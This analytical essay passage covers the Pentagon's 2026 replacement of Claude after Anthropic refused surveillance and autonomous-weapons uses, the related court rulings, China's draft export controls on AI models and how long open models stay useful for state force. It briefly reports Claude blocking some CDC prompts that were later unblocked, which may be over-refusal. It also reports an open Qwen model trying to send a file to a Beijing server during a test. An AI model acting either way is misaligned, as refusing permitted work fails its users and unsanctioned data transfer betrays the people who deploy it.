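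A ruler who automates force because he distrusts his officers also needs to test whether a rival general, foreign state or disloyal engineer could take control of the weapons. He probably can't check this himself, so he has to trust the few specialists who can. His regime might test the weapons' obedience more thoroughly than a democracy would, but care less about their accuracy.

An army could also test its weapons in combat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that uncertainty about how well AI weapons work may tempt governments to seek conflicts in which to test them. Combat is a realistic test, but a failure there can kill the army's own soldiers and show the enemy how the weapon works.

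A regime can most easily skip tests when it wants to use force at home. Its weapons may need to work only in a few familiar places, such as the main squares of the capital, which takes far fewer trials than preparing for a war abroad. Protesters are also less likely than an army to have jammers. Surveillance needs even less testing, because police can tolerate many errors. Armed drones above a crowd still have to distinguish protesters from police, and protesters could make that harder by dressing like the police. If a drone fired on the police, the ruler could lose the loyalty of people he still needs.

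## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best-documented case of an AI company refusing a government and the government finding other suppliers. Anthropic's lawsuits made public emails, memos and sworn statements that would normally have stayed private. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the cases in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes most of them in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

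### What Claude's contract already allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later built Claude Gov, a separate set of versions for national security users, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. By early 2026 Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on unclassified systems, and the companies behind them had lifted their ordinary safeguards for that use.

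Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were also looser than its public ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban, because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and couldn't alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

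Therefore, the Pentagon could probably have broken either ban without Anthropic finding out, unless somebody leaked it. Instead, it spent months trying to remove the bans, which suggests that officials expected either to follow the contract or to get caught breaking it.

The government's main example of Claude itself refusing work came from outside the military. In 2025 the ordinary commercial model blocked some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to unblock them.

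### Who decides what is lawful enough

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general policy.

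The department's main objection was to a private company having a say in military operations. Officials told Axios that they couldn't negotiate individual uses with a supplier, before or after the fact. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a ban. No commander would want to make that call during a missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself, but an exception that depends on a phone call does give the company a veto.

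Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the broader case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses when the military depends on it, because commanders then can't be sure what they will be able to do.

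Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. On weapons, it said Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes it possible to do things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said these limits came from knowing how the models fail and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

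Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either of the banned uses, mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and autonomous weapons without human involvement (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If he was right about the law, the ban on surveillance ruled out nothing the Pentagon could legally do. But Anthropic worried that analysing large amounts of legally obtained data could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law, and a promise to stay within the law doesn't address that.

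### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and military contractors, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

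Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out period for departments like the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

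### The replacements

OpenAI's deal, announced within hours, confirmed Hegseth's remark that he had other vendors. A source had told Axios that xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification. xAI was also the only frontier developer whose bid covered drone control in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI's bid covered only translating voice commands, and excluded drone control and target selection.

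The Pentagon announced a larger group on 1 May. News reports differ on whether it had seven companies or eight. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that the morning's press release named seven companies (OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection) and that Oracle became the eighth a few hours later. A spokesperson said that some of the companies were still finalising details, so it is not quite accurate to say that all eight had signed.

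Not all eight companies supply a substitute for Claude. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Oracle also mainly supplies computing. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok, offer closed models. Nvidia and Reflection, a startup Nvidia backs, are the two suppliers of open models. Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department" and said the purpose of the whole group was "diversity of supply", because relying on one partner had been irresponsible.

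The Pentagon therefore turned to open models about two months after the first closed replacement, as insurance against another supplier's refusal. The announcement didn't say when any of the models would be available, and no public account describes an open model doing Claude's former work. In this case, switching to a competitor was the quickest way around a refusal, and the government didn't need published weights to do it.

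The Pentagon was much less strict where it had no ready substitute. It kept using Claude against Iran for months, and Breaking Defense reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's strongest hacking model, despite the ban. Michael explained this by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Anthropic was willing to supply Mythos, so this doesn't show that a refusal to supply it would have worked. It does suggest that officials punished the company only as far as they could without losing tools they needed.

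### Two courts, two answers

The government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
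| Who counts as a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate a system, even without malice |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because the contract talks had failed |
| Result | Designation and wider ban struck down | Designation still in force |

Lin had already blocked the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. By August the government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it didn't trust the company. The government had also retreated from Hegseth's announcement. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department told the court that contractors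 could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it. The law firm, which is critical of the ruling, asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk. The majority's reasoning also applies to every other developer of a closed model, including the ones that replaced Anthropic, so officials can now threaten the next supplier that refuses with the same designation.

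On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not publicly ruled on the request by late November.

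Neither side seemed ready to settle. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael again called Anthropic a supply chain risk on television on 20 November, the day after its shares began trading, and complained that its terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Lin's order describes narrower limits in the terms that applied to the Pentagon, so Michael may have meant Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms.

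A victory for Anthropic wouldn't require the Pentagon to use Claude again, because Lin said it may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The courts can stop the government from punishing a company for refusing, but they can't stop it from turning to another supplier.

### Did the refusal change any contract?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may have changed OpenAI's position. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added guardrails on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. The backlash was strong partly because Anthropic had just lost its contract over the same issue. OpenAI's red lines now cover both subjects that Anthropic's did.

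In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the contract, but the "all lawful purposes" clause gives his criticism some support. OpenAI's cloud-only rule may restrict the Pentagon more. The company's head of national security argues that autonomous weapons need a model running on board, though Anthropic disputes that the rule is reassuring.

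The May agreements show less influence. The department described their purpose as "lawful operational use", close to what Hegseth had demanded in January. Google was one of the companies that agreed, although it had left Project Maven in 2018 after its engineers revolted. Some employees still objected in 2026. OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned. So far none of this has led another supplier to refuse the Pentagon.

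Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, who fears a "race to the bottom" in which the government rewards the first company willing to cross an ethical line. A line shared by several companies is hard to hold. If four frontier developers each had an 80% chance of refusing some use and decided independently, the chance that all four would refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With eight developers, it falls to 17%. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. They might all refuse after a public outcry, or all give in after seeing one of them punished.

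If the closed developers all refused a task, the Pentagon could still use an open model that was good enough for it. This is probably the most important effect of adding Nvidia and Reflection, although the Pentagon didn't need them to replace Claude.

The punishment also affects which companies can afford to refuse. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Yet it raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. A startup that sells mainly to the military would have much more to lose from the same label.

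### A government with fewer constraints

The Pentagon replaced Claude with suppliers that accepted its terms, even though the United States has independent courts, a free press and employees who can resign in protest. These institutions did protect the company. Lin's injunction kept other customers from having to drop Anthropic, and the publicity apparently led OpenAI to add some wording.

A ruler who controls the courts could avoid most of this. He could force a domestic company to supply its model, which Hegseth threatened to do but didn't. He could also ignore a contract's limits with less risk, since staff who noticed would have nowhere to report it. The company would have little reason to refuse openly, so outsiders might never hear of a dispute.

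The Pentagon added an open model only after it had turned to other substitutes, and it never had to depend on an open model alone. Its experience is therefore little guide to how well a government with no frontier developer of its own would manage, since that government might have to turn to an open model first.

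## Whether strong open models will keep being released

A government without a frontier developer can fall back on an open model only while somebody keeps publishing strong ones. In 2026 most of these came from Chinese companies. According to @IT's summary of its analysis, RedMonk lists only a few exceptions among the largest and most capable open models, such as Nemotron, from Nvidia, and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines. RedMonk also cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of businesses' token use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026.

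The supply of strong open models therefore depends on whether a few Chinese companies want to publish their models and whether the Chinese government lets them. Both became less certain in the autumn of 2026.

### What China's draft would restrict

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, companies would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three tests:

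- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

No Chinese model released by 20 October seems to have reached the training-compute threshold. The largest training run used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already had more than 2 trillion parameters.

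A model can pass one test and fail the other if it has a mixture-of-experts design, which many Chinese developers use. Such a model uses only a small share of its weights for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights, uses 5% of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. By the formula in the section on chips, training takes 6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the model used every weight for every token, training would take 3.6 × 10²⁶.

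The top-ten test is the vaguest. ChinaTalk reports that the draft names no ranking body and that the rankings could cover safety, training efficiency or worldwide use as well as performance. A fairly weak but very popular model might therefore need a licence.

The draft is lenient toward open models. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The commerce ministry promised developers who want to publish a covered model automatic licences, granted almost as soon as they file. It explained this in answers to reporters, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

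The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that these concessions aren't in force yet. But companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, including licences that let foreigners use a model's weights. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

As written, the draft wouldn't stop Chinese companies from publishing models, but it would give officials advance notice of the strongest releases and require a licence that they could later refuse. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads it similarly, as a sign that Beijing could shut off the supply but isn't doing so now.

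China's draft export controls may speed up releases in the short run, because models published before the rule is final stay exempt. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft was announced, though nobody has shown that the draft affected the timing. The comment period ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

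Some of the outright bans are more relevant to automated force. Companies would not be allowed to export high-performance AI agents used in defence or core government systems. Akin's summary leaves unclear whether this covers only agents built for China's own systems or also those sold to foreign armies. Companies would need a licence to export voice identification and minority-language translation technology above certain performance levels, which could affect exports of surveillance tools.

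### Alibaba withholds a flagship

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing its weights. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Publishing the weights would have required a licence under the draft, though probably an automatic one. Alibaba promised smaller versions soon (The Straits Times, *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*), presumably with weights.

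No public evidence shows that the draft caused Alibaba's decision, and the company had commercial reasons for it. Alibaba had already been tightening its terms: it released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 under the permissive Apache licence but limited commercial use of the 2.4-trillion version. Moonshot also made its licence stricter between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Such terms won't stop an army from using a model, but a contractor that sells openly in several countries has more to fear from a lawsuit.

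Some developers have also reduced their models' hacking skills. Tencent and Moonshot have done this, as has Alibaba, which removed training data meant to improve attacks but kept data for defensive work. According to Ding and Anderson, Z.ai instead reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. GLM-5.3 later wrote working attacks on Firefox, so a government that wants a hacking tool might prefer it to some newer models. The loss of hacking skills matters much less for planning and surveillance.

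### Who pays for open models

A developer that publishes its weights lets other companies sell access to a model they didn't pay to train. Suppose training costs $300 million and the developer earns $1 on every million tokens it sells, so it has to sell 300 trillion tokens to recover the cost. If rival hosts take two-thirds of token sales, customers have to buy 900 trillion tokens in all before the developer breaks even.

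Companies that publish strong models therefore usually make their money from other products and services. Nvidia sells chips, IBM sells consulting and software, and Alibaba and Google use their models to bring customers to their cloud services. Google and Meta can also pay for models with advertising revenue. RedMonk thinks the economics are hardest for startups like DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have no such business.

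The Chinese state helps fill the gap. China has gone "all in" on open AI, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Three provinces and regions have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half. Beijing also subsidises users' access to models and buys licences for them. RedMonk adds that a state fund of about $8 billion supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, among other companies.

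Luong describes a cycle in which wide use of open models helps Chinese developers improve them, which attracts more users. By March developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. But cheap power and subsidised access would also help a closed model, so they don't guarantee open releases. Luong doesn't settle whether China prefers openness or adopted it for lack of chips. If openness was mainly a way to catch up, companies may close their models once they have enough customers. The paper predates the October draft by almost seven months.

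American companies have switched between open and closed releases in both directions, so a company's past openness is evidently a poor guide to what it will do next. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and later published gpt-oss. Meta kept Muse Spark closed after years of publishing Llama, then released the open Muse Glimmer in August. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025 that open models cost a lot to develop and often lack a clear way to pay for themselves. A year later, Amazon published Ergo, the strongest American open model.

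If Chinese releases stopped, governments would still have models from Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and the French company Mistral. They would immediately lose about three months of progress, the gap between Ergo and the best Chinese open model. American developers also often take more than 100 days to publish a model after announcing it, while Chinese developers usually take 10 to 14, according to RedMonk. The gap could widen if American companies release open models partly to compete with Chinese ones, because they would then have less reason to keep releasing them.

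### American threats against Chinese models

Washington could also reduce the supply. The White House hinted in July at a ban on Chinese models but had not imposed one by mid-October. According to Zhou, Washington was instead relying on limits on government purchases, technical defences against copying and support for American open models. The November chip rule, described in The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), doesn't prohibit anyone from using Chinese models, and there still appears to have been no ban in early December.

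An American ban might push Chinese models off American sites such as Hugging Face, but other sites could host copies. A ban would affect future models more. Z.ai sells access through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and could lose that income under a ban. A developer with less money and fewer chips would probably build weaker models, and would have more reason to charge for the best ones.

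### What each kind of state would lose

The draft concerns transfers abroad, so China's own government would lose nothing. A Chinese police bureau or army unit could still buy access to Qwen4-Max or ask Alibaba to install it. The United States would lose a source of cheap models, but its government can use closed models from several domestic suppliers.

States with good engineers but no frontier developer would lose the most. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) gives the example of India, where businesses that use DeepSeek and Alibaba models can't be sure of future releases. Foreign customers could still use a covered model over the internet, because the draft doesn't restrict hosted access. But the provider could then read their requests and cut them off, as with an American closed model.

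A defence ministry would rather run the model on its own servers, cut off from the internet. Under the draft, installing a covered model abroad counts as an export and needs a licence. The Chinese ministry mentions automatic licences for models that Chinese companies run on their own clouds abroad, but hasn't promised the same for a model on a foreign army's servers. It has promised easier terms for some exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that Beijing promotes. A state's access to the strongest Chinese models could therefore come to depend on its relations with China.

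Such a state may also have doubts about the models it can still download. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, Stan reports. An army could block such transfers by keeping the model off the internet, but that would be harder for a police force that connects the model to live social media.

States that buy finished systems would be less affected, because the draft doesn't cover products made with the listed technologies or small versions of a model that run on a device. A Chinese manufacturer could probably still export a camera with a small language model inside. New controls on drone-related items, which took effect on 18 November, may affect buyers of Chinese drones more than the draft would.

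### How long an old model stays good enough

A government that has saved a copy of a model can use it for as long as it has suitable hardware. The model doesn't get worse at summarising a police report, but it has no information about events after its training. Engineers can fill much of this gap by including current documents in its input or retraining it on recent examples.

RedMonk argues that a model matters once it is "good enough" for practical work, and suggests that closed models first reached that point in November 2025. By that definition, open models reached it between April and July 2026. The judgement concerns ordinary business use, and RedMonk acknowledges that it depends on what counts as good enough. If it is roughly right, a government that downloaded GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 already has a model that can draft, translate and write code well enough for practical work, even if nobody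 ever publishes a better one.

A model's age alone doesn't seem to deter military users, since the Chinese researchers who distilled GPT-3.5 published their paper about three years after that model came out.

An old model ages much faster when the task involves an opponent who keeps improving:

| Task | What would make it harder | How an old open model would age |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising files | New names and events | Slowly |
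| Monitoring social media | People inventing new code words | Slowly, if officers keep supplying examples |
| Recognising vehicles on board | New vehicles, camouflage and decoys | Hardly relevant, since a small image model does the work |
| Hacking | Defenders using newer models to find and fix flaws | Quickly |
| Planning against another army | The enemy's better models | Quickly |

Epoch's index gives a rough idea of how fast an army using open models could fall behind if new releases stopped. In early 2026 the best open models trailed the closed ones by 8 points, and closed models had been gaining about a point a month. If open releases had stopped then and closed models had kept that pace, the gap would be 32 points after two years. In the past, the length of tasks that models could handle doubled with every 5 points, so closed models could then handle tasks more than 80 times as long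 as open ones could. That rate may not hold over so many points, but an army could lose a war of planning and hacking even with a much smaller gap.

Police monitoring could also become a contest. If dissidents used newer models to disguise their posts, an old classifier would miss more of them, though the police would still have more computers and staff.

The end of open releases would matter most for skills that no open model has yet. In the formula for delay, the capability lag would never end, because no open model would ever have the skill. A ruler who wanted software to replace his supervising officers would then have to find a willing supplier, steal a model or train one himself, perhaps by distillation if a closed model already had the skill.
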